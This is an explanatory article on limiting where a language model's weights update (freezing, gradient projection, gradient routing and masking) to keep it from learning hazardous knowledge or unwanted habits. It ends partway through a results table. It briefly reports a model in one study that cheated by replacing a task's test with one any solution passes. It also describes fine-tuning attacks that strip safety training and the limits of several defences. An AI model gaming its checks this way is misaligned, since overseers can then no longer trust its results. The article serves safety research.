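# Can Restricting Where Weights Update Stop a Model from Learning a Behavior?

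## How training changes weights and how updates can be restricted

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends mainly on a large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusting the weights slightly. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, can have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and by default any training example can change any of them. Developers can restrict these updates by keeping some weights fixed, or by letting one kind of example change one part of the network and another kind change a different part.

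AI safety researchers study such restrictions because training can teach a model things its developer does not want it to learn, such as hazardous knowledge about pathogens or a habit of cheating on tests. If a harmful skill depends on certain weights changing, freezing those weights might prevent the model from learning it. But the model might learn the same skill by changing other weights. Sceptics expect this, and researchers disagree about how often it happens. Some researchers want to protect the weights that already produce a good behavior. Others let the model learn the unwanted behavior or knowledge in a part of the network set aside for it, then delete that part. Some developers would rather leave the dangerous data out of training or make the finished model harder to retrain.

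### What one training step does

A network consists of layers of simple units, and a weight is the strength of the connection between two units (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In the forward pass, the software combines an input with the first layer's weights, passes the results to the next layer, and repeats this until the last layer produces the output. The intermediate results, called activations, change with each input, while the weights stay the same until training changes them.

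The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's output was. A language model predicts the next token of a text, which is a word or a piece of one. Its usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was one half, the loss is about 0.7, and if it was one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6.

The gradient then tells the software, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Software computes it in a backward pass, which starts from the loss and works back through the layers one at a time. The update follows from it:

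new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

Training moves each weight slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. In practice, the software adds up the gradients from a batch of examples before it updates the weights. Each example contributes its own term to the sum, so the software can change one example's contribution without affecting the others. Every restriction that depends on the example relies on this.

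Developers repeat the update step many times, in stages. Pretraining runs over billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of data, for instance to make the model more polite or better at reading medical images. The developer may supply good answers for the model to imitate, or let the model produce its own answers and reward the better ones, which is reinforcement learning. The update rule has the same form in both stages, and a developer can restrict updates in either one. The fine-tuned model's weights are the pretrained weights plus the sum of the fine-tuning updates.

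### Ways to restrict an update

Freezing, the crudest restriction, leaves a chosen set of weights unchanged for every example in a training run. Frozen weights still take part in the forward pass, and the gradient still passes back through them to earlier layers, so the rest of the network continues to learn and can still use what they compute.

A developer can also freeze the entire original model and train only an adapter, which is a small set of added weights. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin tables to a large table of weights. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights, while a LoRA adapter of rank 8 for that table has 65,536. Most people who use adapters want to save memory and computing time, not make the model safer. An adapter limits where new learning is stored, but that does not necessarily limit what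 the model can learn.

Projecting an update removes only part of it. Suppose a developer has found a direction, some particular mixture of weight changes, that would disturb a behavior worth keeping. Write the gradient as a list of numbers g and the protected direction as a list u of length one. The software works out how much of g lies along u and subtracts it:

g′ = g − (g · u)u

Suppose two weights have gradient (3, 1), and the protected direction is the one in which both rise by the same amount. The part of the gradient along that direction is (2, 2), and subtracting it leaves (1, −1). The update then moves the weights by equal amounts in opposite directions, so both weights change but the protected combination, their sum, stays fixed.

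A gradient mask sets chosen parts of the gradient to zero. The most direct form masks the gradients of the weights themselves. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) uses this form on two kinds of text: forget data, whose effect on the model is unwanted, and retain data, which the model should still learn from. For an example labeled as forget data, the software computes the whole gradient and then, just before the update, zeroes the entries for all weights outside a small reserved set.

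A weight can still change when its gradient is zero. Many training programs keep a running average of past gradients, which can keep changing a weight after its current gradient reaches zero, and many also shrink all weights slightly at every step. To keep a weight fixed, a developer has to exclude it from the update altogether. Adam, the most common update rule, also divides each weight's update by an estimate of its usual gradient size. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, point out that this division would cancel the overall change of scale their masks produce, so they compute the estimate from the unmasked gradient.

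The mask can also act on activations. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) does this with a stop-gradient, which passes a value forward unchanged but blocks the gradient on its way back. This changes what the network learns from an example without changing its output for that example. The mask can take any value on each connection, so it can weaken a gradient as well as block it, but in most of the paper's experiments it is either 0 or 1.

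Masking activations and masking weights have different effects. Suppose an input passes through three weights, p, then q, then r. A mask on the gradient of q keeps q fixed while p and r update normally. A stop-gradient on the output of q also keeps q fixed, but it stops p from updating too, because p's gradient has to pass back through that point. The weight r comes after that point, so it still updates. In a real network, the gradient has other paths to the early layers, so they receive a distorted gradient instead of none.

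Shilov and colleagues favor masking the weights' gradients over masking activations with a stop-gradient, because a stop-gradient disturbs the training of weights nobody meant to restrict and lets forget data change weights just downstream of the blocked point. They compared the two methods in a model of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the forget data. After a full training run, the activation-masked model had losses similar to those that a model trained without the biology articles reached about 20 percent of the way through its run, so activation masking made training much less compute-efficient. However, this result comes from one small model, and the team was comparing its own variant with an older one that also masked fewer layers.

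Freezing and adapter training apply to all the data in a run, and projection usually does too. Developers normally vary masks, by contrast, from example to example. A mask that is the same for every example amounts to a freeze, apart from the complications with running averages. Using masks to make different data update different parts of a network is called gradient routing.

Some designs combine the types. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) uses a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer holds many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Its training software freezes the parts that all tokens share, whatever the data. Hazardous text updates only a designated group of experts, general text updates only the original experts, and both update the routers. Ward and colleagues freeze a base model and attach two adapters. An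 automatic monitor checks each of the model's attempts at a task. Attempts flagged as cheating update only one adapter, while all other attempts update both.

### A network with two weights

The difficulty with all this shows up in a network small enough to work out by hand. It has two weights, a and b, and computes

f(x) = (a + b)x

Both weights start at 0, so the output is 0 for any input. The only training example is x = 1 with target 1, where an output of 1 represents the behavior the developer hopes to keep the model from learning. The loss is the squared error, (a + b − 1)², which starts at 1. Its gradient with respect to each weight is 2(a + b − 1), which starts at −2. The step size is 0.5.

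If we freeze a, training moves only b, from 0 to 0 − 0.5 × (−2) = 1. The output becomes (0 + 1) × 1 = 1 and the loss is 0, so training ends after one step. The network has learned the unwanted target completely. Freezing a didn't prevent this because b can change the output in every way that a can.

Suppose the developer then deletes b by setting it to 0, which researchers call ablation. The output returns to (0 + 0) × 1 = 0. The training run was identical to the one in which freezing failed, but this time the developer treated b as a removable parameter, a weight set aside to hold unwanted learning and to be deleted before anyone uses the model.

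It still mattered that a was frozen. If both weights had been free to move, a step size of 0.5 would have overshot to a sum of 2, but a step size of 0.25 would have moved each weight to 0.5. Deleting b would then have left an output of 0.5, half of the behavior. The example also makes deletion look better than it might in practice, because b held nothing useful. In a real network, wanted and unwanted learning may share weights, and deleting those weights can remove some ability that the developer wanted to keep.

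### What it can mean to stop a behavior

A claim that a restriction "stopped" a behavior can describe three situations. The network may never have learned the behavior, so there is nothing to remove. It may have learned the behavior in removable parameters, so the model is free of it only after those parameters are deleted. Or it may have learned the behavior through different weights, layers or features than usual. This last case is called relocation, and it happened in the two-weight network when a was frozen and b stayed in place.

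The protected weights stay unchanged in all three cases, so checking them cannot tell the cases apart. The developer has to test the model's behavior, and a model that has not learned an unwanted behavior may still learn it from more unwanted data. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports freezing a band of layers linked to a model's refusals of harmful requests. The freeze preserved those refusals when five of a hundred fine-tuning examples were harmful, and the model still learned its intended task. However, the freeze does not protect against someone who can choose the share of harmful examples.

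Relocation is possible because large networks have more weights than a behavior requires, and many different settings of those weights produce the same behavior. In the two-weight network, for example, every pair of values that sums to 1 gives the unwanted output. *Safety Anchor* (2026) tested a related restriction, which lets all weights move but keeps them within a fixed distance of their safe starting values. Between steps 60 and 600 of training, the model's score for harmful answers rose while the distance hardly changed. The paper's explanation is that training had found another configuration, no further from the starting values, that did the harmful task.

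### Capability and propensity

It also matters whether the developer wants to prevent a capability or a propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a model is able to do and a propensity as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that could find the best way to assign staff to tasks but regularly fails to because it favors some workers by age or gender. The paper also notes that more of a capability generally helps with a task, whereas too much or too little of a propensity such as caution can do damage. Regulators have started to use the distinction. According to CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice has AI developers examine propensities,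 such as a tendency to make up facts, alongside capabilities.

Restricted updates need different evidence depending on whether they target a capability or a propensity. A model that performs badly when asked may still have the knowledge in its weights, so a common check for a missing capability is a relearning test, which retrains the model on forget data and measures how much training restores the lost ability. For a propensity, the evidence is how often the behavior occurs when the model is free to choose, even if the ability remains. The cheating that Ward and colleagues studied is a propensity, because the model could already cheat before training changed how often it did. In one of their tasks, the model had to return both an arithmetic solution and the test that checks it, and it could cheat by replacing the test with one that any solution would pass. After a preparatory round of fine-tuning,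 the model cheated in some way on 4.7 percent of its attempts. After ordinary training by reward, it replaced the test on most attempts.

### Who trains the model afterwards

Freezes, masks and projections are instructions in the training software, and a file of finished weights does not contain them. A developer can apply them at every step of its own training, but anyone else who trains the model decides which weights may change.

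This happens most plainly with open-weight models, which anyone can download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that users can modify these models however they like, and Bengio and colleagues add that a developer cannot recall the weights after release. A fine-tuning attack is further training meant to undo a model's safeguards or restore knowledge its developer removed. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects several reported cases. In one, a team spent less than $200 on computing to undo the safety training of an open model with 70 billion weights.

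Some companies also let customers fine-tune a closed model on their own data without giving them the weights, and the same survey cites researchers who removed a closed model's protections through such a service. The customer picks the data, but the company runs the training software and can impose a freeze or a projection when training on that data. Much of the practical interest in freezing concerns this arrangement. Such a company could well encounter the case in *Refusal Localizes*, where a handful of harmful examples get into the training data by accident.

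Developers can't control how people modify downloadable weights, so the standard of proof is higher for open models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes judging an open model by the capability a well-resourced person could draw out through fine-tuning, regardless of how the model behaves at release. By that standard, a restriction used during training counts only to the extent that the resulting weights make the behavior hard to relearn.

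## The case for freezing or projecting updates

A company that fine-tunes a model for a customer usually starts from a model that already behaves well. For instance, the model might already refuse dangerous requests, and the customer wants it to summarize conversations too. Supporters of freezing and projection argue that learning to summarize rarely requires changing the weights behind the refusals. Many settings of a large network's weights work equally well for a task, so training can avoid the settings that disturb the refusals. These methods also don't require the company to know which of the customer's examples are harmful.

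Such protection is useful even when nobody intends harm. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Meta's chatbot Llama-2-7B-Chat on about 50,000 ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful test requests that the model failed to refuse rose from 3 to 87 percent. These figures exaggerate the danger, because refusals were identified only by phrases that signal one. When GPT-4 rated the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, the average rose from 1.06 to 2.25.

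### Origins in continual learning

The idea of protecting weights comes from continual learning, the study of how to train one network on a series of tasks. Ordinary training on a second task changes any weight if doing so lowers the new loss, even a weight the first task depends on, so performance on the first task can collapse. Researchers have known of this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, since the late 1980s.

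Mallya and Lazebnik (2018), in *PackNet*, reserved separate weights for each task. They trained a network on the first task, set the smallest weights in each layer to zero, and briefly retrained the remaining weights to recover the lost accuracy. They then froze the retrained weights, used the zeroed ones to learn the second task, and repeated the process for each new task. Switching off all weights added after a given task restores the network's exact outputs for that task. Starting from a general image classifier, they added three more specialized tasks, such as telling bird species apart, with accuracy close to that of separately trained networks.

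*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task* (Serrà, Surís and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that learns which units to use for each task. Each task has its own mask, a list of numbers that multiply the units' outputs. Training pushes these numbers toward 0 or 1. During later tasks, the method reduces the gradient of any weight that connects two units an earlier task relied on. If both units have a mask value of 1, the weight does not change. The paper reports 45 to 80 percent less forgetting than with earlier methods.

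Both methods need a label for the current task to pick the right mask, and a chatbot's requests don't come with one. Reserving weights also leaves fewer for each new task. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2020) therefore protects directions instead of weights. For a sample of old examples, the method stores the gradient of the network's output, which shows how a small change to each weight would alter that output. It then removes the part of every later update that lies along these directions.

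### What projection guarantees

The projection formula for a single protected direction extends to several. Write the protected directions as the columns of a table U, chosen so that each has length one and all are perpendicular to one another. Because the columns are perpendicular, the parts of the gradient g that lie along them do not overlap, and their sum is UUᵀg. Subtracting it gives

g′ = g − UUᵀg

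Suppose there are two weights, the only protected direction is (1, 0), and the gradient is (3, 4). Then Uᵀg = 3 and UUᵀg = (3, 0), so g′ = (0, 4). The first weight doesn't change, and the second changes as it would have without the projection.

To see why this protects old behavior, let f(w) be the network's output on a protected example when its weights are w. An update changes the weights by Δ = −ηg′, where η is the step size. For a small update,

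f(w + Δ) ≈ f(w) + ∇f(w) · Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

Here ∇f(w) is the gradient of the output, and H describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The middle term is zero because Δ is perpendicular to all the stored directions, and ∇f(w) is one of them or a mixture of them. The output therefore stays fixed to first order and changes only through the last term, which shrinks with the square of the step size.

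The model still improves on the new task. In the example, an unrestricted step lowers the new loss by about 25η (3² + 4², times the step size η), and the projected step lowers it by about 16η, which is 36 percent less. Learning stops completely only if the whole gradient lies along protected directions.

The guarantee weakens over many steps because the stored directions were computed from the network as it was at the start. Suppose the output on an old example is f = a − b²/2, and the weights a and b both start at 0. The gradient of the output there is (1, 0), so projection protects that direction. If the new task's gradient stays at (3, 4) and the step size is 0.01, each projected step changes b by −0.04. After one step the old output has changed by only −0.0008, but after a hundred steps b is −4 and the output has changed by −8. The gradient of the old output is then (1, 4), most of which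 lies outside the stored direction. Without projection, the output would have changed by −11. Smaller steps don't help, because a thousand steps of a tenth the size end at the same place. A developer can recompute the directions during training, but that takes more computation and requires keeping some of the old examples.

*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) describes a way to protect old outputs for longer. A layer multiplies its input x by its weights W. If every change ΔW satisfies ΔWx = 0 for the old inputs, the layer's results on those inputs stay exactly the same, no matter how large the change is. The next layer then also receives its old inputs, so the same reasoning applies to each layer up to the final output. In this ideal case, the guarantee holds for any number of steps. In practice, the method stores only the main directions in which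 the old inputs vary, so small errors remain. Each protected direction also leaves fewer available for training. A layer with 4,096 inputs has only 4,096 independent directions, and protecting all of them would leave nothing to train.

### Freezing the safety layers

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (ICLR 2025) applies freezing to chatbots' refusals. It reports that a few adjacent layers in the middle of a model are crucial for telling malicious questions from normal ones. The researchers located these "safety layers" by finding the depth at which the activations for malicious and normal questions begin to diverge. They refined the boundaries using harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, which chatbots sometimes refuse. They multiplied the weights in a candidate group of layers by a constant and counted how many of these questions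 the model refused. A large change in the count indicated that the group mattered for refusal.

Their method, safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT), freezes the safety layers and trains the rest. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* lists the published ranges of frozen layers for four models, which cover 7 of 32 layers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 9 of 32 in Llama-2-7b-chat, 6 of 18 in gemma-2b-it and 5 of 32 in Phi-3-mini. The original tests included ordinary instruction data and backdoor data, which trains a model to misbehave when a request contains a certain trigger. The researchers report that SPPFT preserved safety much better than full fine-tuning, with similar task performance and less computation.

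SPPFT lacks PackNet's exact guarantee. The layers below the frozen group still change, so the frozen weights receive different inputs, and the layers above can learn to use the frozen layers' outputs differently. The case for the method therefore depends on experiments, but in a later test with 100 harmful examples, the four models refused at most 19 percent of harmful requests. Like any freeze, SPPFT also requires the developer to run the fine-tuning.

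### Projecting updates to protect refusals

*SafeGrad* (2025) uses projection much as continual learning does. At each step, it computes one gradient for the customer's task and another for a safety loss, which compares the model's token probabilities with those of a safe reference model. If lowering one loss would raise the other, it subtracts the part of the task gradient that lies along the safety gradient. With a safety gradient of (1, 0), a task gradient of (−3, 4) becomes (0, 4), while (3, 4) stays the same because that update already lowers both losses. Recomputing the safety gradient at every step keeps its direction from becoming outdated. The paper's argument for projection is that methods that only train on both goals at once become much less effective as the share of harmful examples rises.

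Hsu and colleagues wanted a method that needs neither safety examples nor extra training. Safe LoRA waits until fine-tuning is over and then alters the finished adapter. It uses two versions of a model that many companies publish anyway, the base model and the chat model trained from it. For each layer, the software subtracts one set of weights from the other:

V = W(chat) − W(base)

If ΔW is the adapter's change to that layer, its projection is

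ΔW′ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹VᵀΔW

which is the part of the change that can be built from the columns of V. The software compares the directions of ΔW and ΔW′ and replaces the first with the second only where they differ by more than a set amount.

Safe LoRA does the reverse of the projection used in continual learning. It keeps the part of an update that lies along the protected directions and discards the rest, so with the direction (1, 0) it would turn (3, 4) into (3, 0). Safe LoRA assumes that V defines a region of weight changes connected with safety, and that an update inside this region will be safe. This is a weaker justification than the first-order argument, because V contains everything that chat training changed, including manners and formatting. The formula also ignores an update's sign, so −V, which would undo the chat training altogether, counts as inside the region.

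Even so, the results on Llama-2-7B-Chat were strong. The original model failed to refuse 3.03 percent of the harmful test requests.

| Fine-tuning data | Not refused, ordinary LoRA | Not refused, Safe LoRA | Usefulness, ordinary LoRA → Safe LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 harmful examples | 95.76% | 3.03% | 4.54 → 6.34 (conversation score out of 10) |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 45.45% | 8.79% | 50.66% → 49.79% (word overlap with reference summaries) |
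| About 50,000 ordinary instructions | 86.67% | 6.67% | 5.06 → 5.62 (conversation score out of 10) |

The first row shows the most dramatic result but is the least informative about projection. For that row, the team projected every adapted layer, and the model ended up with almost the same scores as before fine-tuning, when its conversation score was 6.31. That would also happen if the projection had erased nearly everything the adapter learned. It may well have erased a lot, because the experiments used a faster approximation of the formula, VVᵀ divided by the overall size of V, which changes an update's size as well as its direction.

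The second row is better evidence because the original model scored only 34 percent on summaries, so the projected adapter kept nearly all of the new skill while losing most of the harm. The team projected seven layers in this test. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed projection in about 35 percent of its adapted layers, compared with 11 percent for Llama-2, which the team attributes to weaker safety training in the original Llama-3 model.

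Hsu and colleagues also compared Safe LoRA with a much simpler defense, adding a few examples of safe answers to the fine-tuning data. For Llama-3 fine-tuned on the mixed data, this worked slightly better, leaving 8.48 percent of harmful requests unrefused, against 10.30 percent for Safe LoRA. It failed when the model was fine-tuned on the 50,000 ordinary instructions, leaving 80 percent of harmful requests unrefused. However, the team always used a tenth as many safe examples as harmful ones, so they added only ten to the 50,000 instructions, and a larger number might have worked better.

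Safe LoRA can handle a customer who uploads harmful data if the company applies the projection before anyone uses the adapter. However, the paper concedes that attackers who know the method might adapt to it.

### A mask inside the model

In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to extend protection to downloadable models by building a gradient mask into the model itself. After the last layer, they inserted a component that lets activations pass forward but blocks the gradients of harmful examples.

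The provider first runs a set of harmful questions and answers through the model and records the activations after the last layer. It then looks for directions that none of these activations use, which together make up their null space. Let h be the activations for one token, written as a row of numbers, and let P be the table that picks out the part of h in those unused directions. For the recorded harmful examples hP is zero, while for ordinary text it is usually larger. The component outputs

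(hPhᵀ)h

which is h multiplied by a single number. When the backward pass computes the gradient with respect to h, every term contains the factor hP. If hP is zero, the gradient is zero too, and the harmful example cannot change any earlier layer. A second component then reverses the multiplication, so the model's answers stay the same.

For harmful examples, the exact version would multiply h by zero, and no later component could recover the original h. The version in the experiments therefore uses directions that are only approximately unused. It divides the length of hP by the length of h and sets the gradient to zero if the ratio is below a threshold.

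Tests of this component used Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, with harmful questions from three public collections. Without the component, training on harmful examples raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 1 to 74 percent for Llama on one collection, and from 7 to 21.5 percent for Qwen on another. With it, the share stayed exactly at its starting value, between 1 and 7 percent, in all six combinations of model and collection.

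These perfect results follow from the design of the test. The team set the threshold high enough to block every harmful example the provider held, and the attacker's training data came from those same examples. The tests also trained only the last five layers, which all come before the component, so the harmful data could not change them. On the hardest collection, the threshold also blocked 21 percent of harmless examples for Qwen and 31 percent for Llama, so the models could not learn from those.

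The threat model is narrow. It covers a "partially protected" release, in which most weights are open but the provider keeps the inserted component in place, perhaps by encrypting it or merging it with neighboring computations. It excludes attackers who delete, bypass, replace or retrain the component. Huang and colleagues argue that such attacks would require far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning, but they support this with theory rather than by attempting one. They also limit the attacker to supervised fine-tuning with about 100 harmful examples and one 80 GB GPU.

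Even within these limits, harmful examples unlike the provider's own can pass the threshold. Each one changes the activations that the blocking depends on, and large enough updates can break it. Collecting more harmful examples helps only up to a point, because they use more of the available directions. In the team's tests, an exact null space existed for only tens of examples, and with very large sets the approximate version also separates harmful from harmless text less reliably.

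### Keeping an old behavior and preventing a new one

Continual learning methods succeed when a network keeps its old skills and also learns a new one. *PackNet* succeeded because the network learned to recognize birds while the weights for its first task stayed frozen. The same result would have been a failure for a developer who wanted to stop the network from learning to recognize birds. Old skills are easy to protect when a network has spare capacity, but the network can also use that capacity to learn unwanted behaviors.

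Supporters can reasonably reply that keeping a model's refusals fixed prevents compliance, because a model cannot both refuse a request and comply with it. This holds only for requests whose outputs stay fixed. The projection formula covers the stored examples and anything else that depends on the same directions, but a harmful request in another language or style may depend on different directions. SPPFT and Safe LoRA don't fix the output for any particular request.

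The reply does not work for a new capability, such as knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The only old behavior that conflicts with this knowledge is the model's wrong answers to an endless variety of questions. To block the learning, a developer would have to protect every direction that lowers the loss on the harmful data, which is a different set from the directions that old skills use. Finding these directions requires harmful data, and they change during training. *Gradient Immunity* comes closest because it blocks harmful examples directly, but it blocks only those that resemble examples the provider already has.

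## The case for confining unwanted learning and deleting it

Blocking a model from learning something new is difficult. While the loss on a hazardous text is high, its gradient tends to stay large, and training will change any unblocked weight that can lower the loss. A developer can instead let the model learn the material in a few reserved weights, then delete those weights before releasing the model.

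The two-weight network shows why confining unwanted learning might work better than blocking it. The gradient for the weight a was 2(a + b − 1). Once b had learned the target by reaching 1, this gradient was zero, so a would have stayed at 0 even if the developer had unfrozen it. When one part of a network has already learned something, training no longer pushes the other parts to learn it.

Reserving weights for the unwanted learning before training also means the developer knows which ones to delete. Researchers who try to remove a concept from an ordinary model must first find the weights responsible for it, and the model can relearn the concept very quickly afterwards. Cloud and colleagues suggest that this may happen because the right weights are so hard to identify after training. Reserving weights can also give the developer two models from one training run, such as a complete one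 for a vetted biosecurity laboratory and one without the reserved weights for everyone else. Data filtering, which leaves the hazardous text out of training, produces only the restricted model, so a developer who wants both has to train twice.

### Weighting the backward pass

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes how the backward pass adds up gradients. A unit's output v usually affects the loss through several later units. Ordinary training adds up these effects, while gradient routing first multiplies each one by a number α that the developer chooses for each example and each connection:

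routed gradient at v = sum over later units u of α × (routed gradient at u) × (∂u/∂v)

The last factor is how much u changes when v changes slightly. If every α is 1, the result is the ordinary gradient. Suppose v feeds two later units, and its effect on the loss is 0.6 through one and −0.2 through the other, so the ordinary gradient at v is 0.4. If the developer sets α to 0 on the connection that contributes 0.6, the gradient becomes −0.2, and training pushes v in the opposite direction. A mask on activations can therefore distort what earlier layers learn, while later layers learn as usual.

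Cloud and colleagues first tried this on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Their network compressed each image into 32 numbers, called its encoding, and reconstructed the image from them. Images of 0 to 4 could update the network only through the top half of the encoding, and images of 5 to 9 only through the bottom half. A penalty on large numbers in the encoding pushed unneeded ones toward zero. The two groups are hard to separate, because a network trained on only one group produces encodings from which the other can also be reconstructed with little error.

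To check the split, the team trained an extra decoder on each half of the encoding without letting it change the encoding. The decoder for the bottom half reconstructed the digits 5 to 9 but drew nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. The result hardly varied over 20 runs.

A second experiment used a language model with 303 million weights. Each layer of the model reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. Wherever the next token was "California", the team blocked the gradient through all but one entry of this list in layers 6 to 18. After training, "California" was the token most closely aligned with that entry. "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also near the top, although the team had not blocked any gradients for them. Adding a number to the entry made the model write about California.

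Related learning had collected in the same place even though it wasn't labeled. This effect, called absorption, matters most when labels are missing. The experiment doesn't rule out that the rest of the network also stored information about California, because the team steered the model with this entry rather than deleting it.

### Expand, Route, Ablate

Cloud and colleagues combined routing with deletion to remove knowledge, in a procedure they call Expand, Route, Ablate. They tested it on a 28-million-weight model and a collection of simple children's stories. The forget data was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about 20 percent of the total.

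1. **Expand.** The developer adds new units with random starting weights to chosen layers.
2. **Route.** The enlarged model trains from scratch on all the stories. For selected tokens in the forget stories, the software lowers the step size for the original units in those layers, sometimes below zero, which pushes them away from predicting the token. The new units learn normally.
3. **Ablate.** The developer deletes the new units and trains the model very briefly on retain data to repair the damage.

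When every forget story was correctly labeled, Expand, Route, Ablate had no clear advantage over existing methods. Data filtering held up best in a relearning test. After a correction for general damage, Expand, Route, Ablate only matched representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which scrambles a finished model's activations on unwanted text. The procedure beat filtering when many labels were missing. Its performance on retain data worsened in proportion to the amount of data the team routed.

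The damage was also large in a model with 700 million weights. The team picked 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "genome" and "PCR", and routed them to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by even more, 1.94, on general web text. The team then trained the model for 32 steps on general text and ran a short relearning test with two virology texts. Afterwards, the loss was 0.03 above its original value on general text and 0.18 above it on virology texts. The deletion had removed something specific to virology, but a little training repaired most of the initial damage.

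### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues designed Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), published in December 2025, to cause less damage. It works on transformers, the usual design for language models. Each transformer layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP, a block of hidden units that processes each token separately. In their largest experiment, the researchers reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in every layer as removable parameters.

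SGTM divides the training data into three subsets:

| Training data | Forward pass | Weights that update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labeled forget data | Whole network | Removable weights only |
| Labeled retain data | Removable weights set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabeled data | Whole network | All weights |

For forget data, SGTM masks the gradients of weights, because a stop-gradient on activations would still let the weights just after them update. In an MLP, a stop-gradient on the hidden units blocks updates to W₁, the matrix that computes them, but not to W₂, the matrix that maps them to the output. SGTM masks the gradients of both matrices, except for the weights of the reserved units.

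Shilov and colleagues tested whether W₂ mattered by leaving it and the matching attention weights unmasked. Compared with the standard version, the model ended training with a lower loss on retain data but kept more biology knowledge at the same level of general performance.

SGTM sets the removable weights to zero when training on retain data. Otherwise, the other weights could come to depend on them, and deleting them would damage useful skills. In the two-weight network, deleting b halved a behavior that both weights shared. If b is set to zero whenever the network trains on a wanted behavior, a has to learn all of it. The largest experiment zeroed the removable weights on only 10 percent of the non-biology articles. It treated the rest as unlabeled, so the removable weights could still learn any biology in them.

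In the Wikipedia experiment mentioned earlier, articles labeled as biology made up 3.7 percent of the text. The researchers compared SGTM with a weak filter, which left out only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also left out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. At any given loss on general articles, the SGTM model had a higher loss on biology than either filtered model. The results were similar when the researchers used articles on the military and warfare as forget data.

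### What Selective Gradient Masking costs

Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so Shilov and colleagues converted them into differences in computing. They trained ordinary models of four sizes and fitted a curve relating computing to loss. A 5 percent penalty means that an ordinary model would need 5 percent less computing to reach the same loss as the model being tested.

| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on medicine, chemistry and environment | Penalty on general knowledge |
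| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |

The goal is a high penalty on biology and low penalties in the other two columns. The negative numbers arise because the filtered models spent the same total computing on fewer subjects and so saw more general text. The paper's introduction and one sentence of its appendix give SGTM's general penalty as 6 percent, but the results section and the detailed comparison both give 5 percent. Either figure understates what a developer would lose by choosing SGTM over filtering, because the gap between the two methods is 15 to 20 percentage points.

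The standard version of SGTM also fails to provide a good complete model, because its penalty on biology was already 85 percent before deletion. A biosecurity laboratory would have gained little from keeping the removable weights. A modified version reserved 256 hidden units per layer and let biology text update W₂ and the weights that represent individual tokens. This reduced the biology penalty before deletion to 30 percent, with almost no loss of general performance. After deletion the penalty was 88 percent, somewhat below what filtering achieved, so a developer who wants a capable complete model has to accept less thorough removal.

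These models are thousands of times smaller than the largest commercial ones. They were too small for tests of dangerous skills, so the team measured only how well they predicted text. Shilov and colleagues also expect that someone could restore a missing capability by putting the dangerous information in the prompt, which is also a weakness of filtering.

### A module for each domain

SGTM's removable weights are all for one subject. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each sensitive domain its own removable module, a small group of extra hidden units in every layer. They call the method gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). The ordinary MLP remains as a core that is always active, and each layer's output is

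output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. No router chooses among the modules. During training the data's label determines which one is on, and afterwards the developer decides.

When GRAM trains on virology text, the core and the virology module predict the next token together. The module updates on every batch, but the core and the other shared weights update only on a random portion of them. GRAM froze these shared weights on about 70 percent of such batches in a small story model and on half of them in a larger model. On general text, the core always updates. GRAM also switches on and trains a random module for some general batches, so that the core learns to work both with and without modules.

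The older DEMix design shows why the core is useful. It gives each domain its own MLP and has no shared core, so each MLP has to learn basic language from its own domain's data. In the story experiment, DEMix performed far worse than GRAM on the small domains and on general stories.

Roland and colleagues measure performance with a compute ratio. They find the point in an ordinary model's training at which it reached the same loss, and divide by the length of its whole run. A ratio of 0.6 means that a model performs as well as the ordinary one did 60 percent of the way through training. This measure shows what freezing the shared weights achieves in the story model:

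| Shared weights on sensitive batches | General stories | Domains switched on | Domains switched off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always frozen | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
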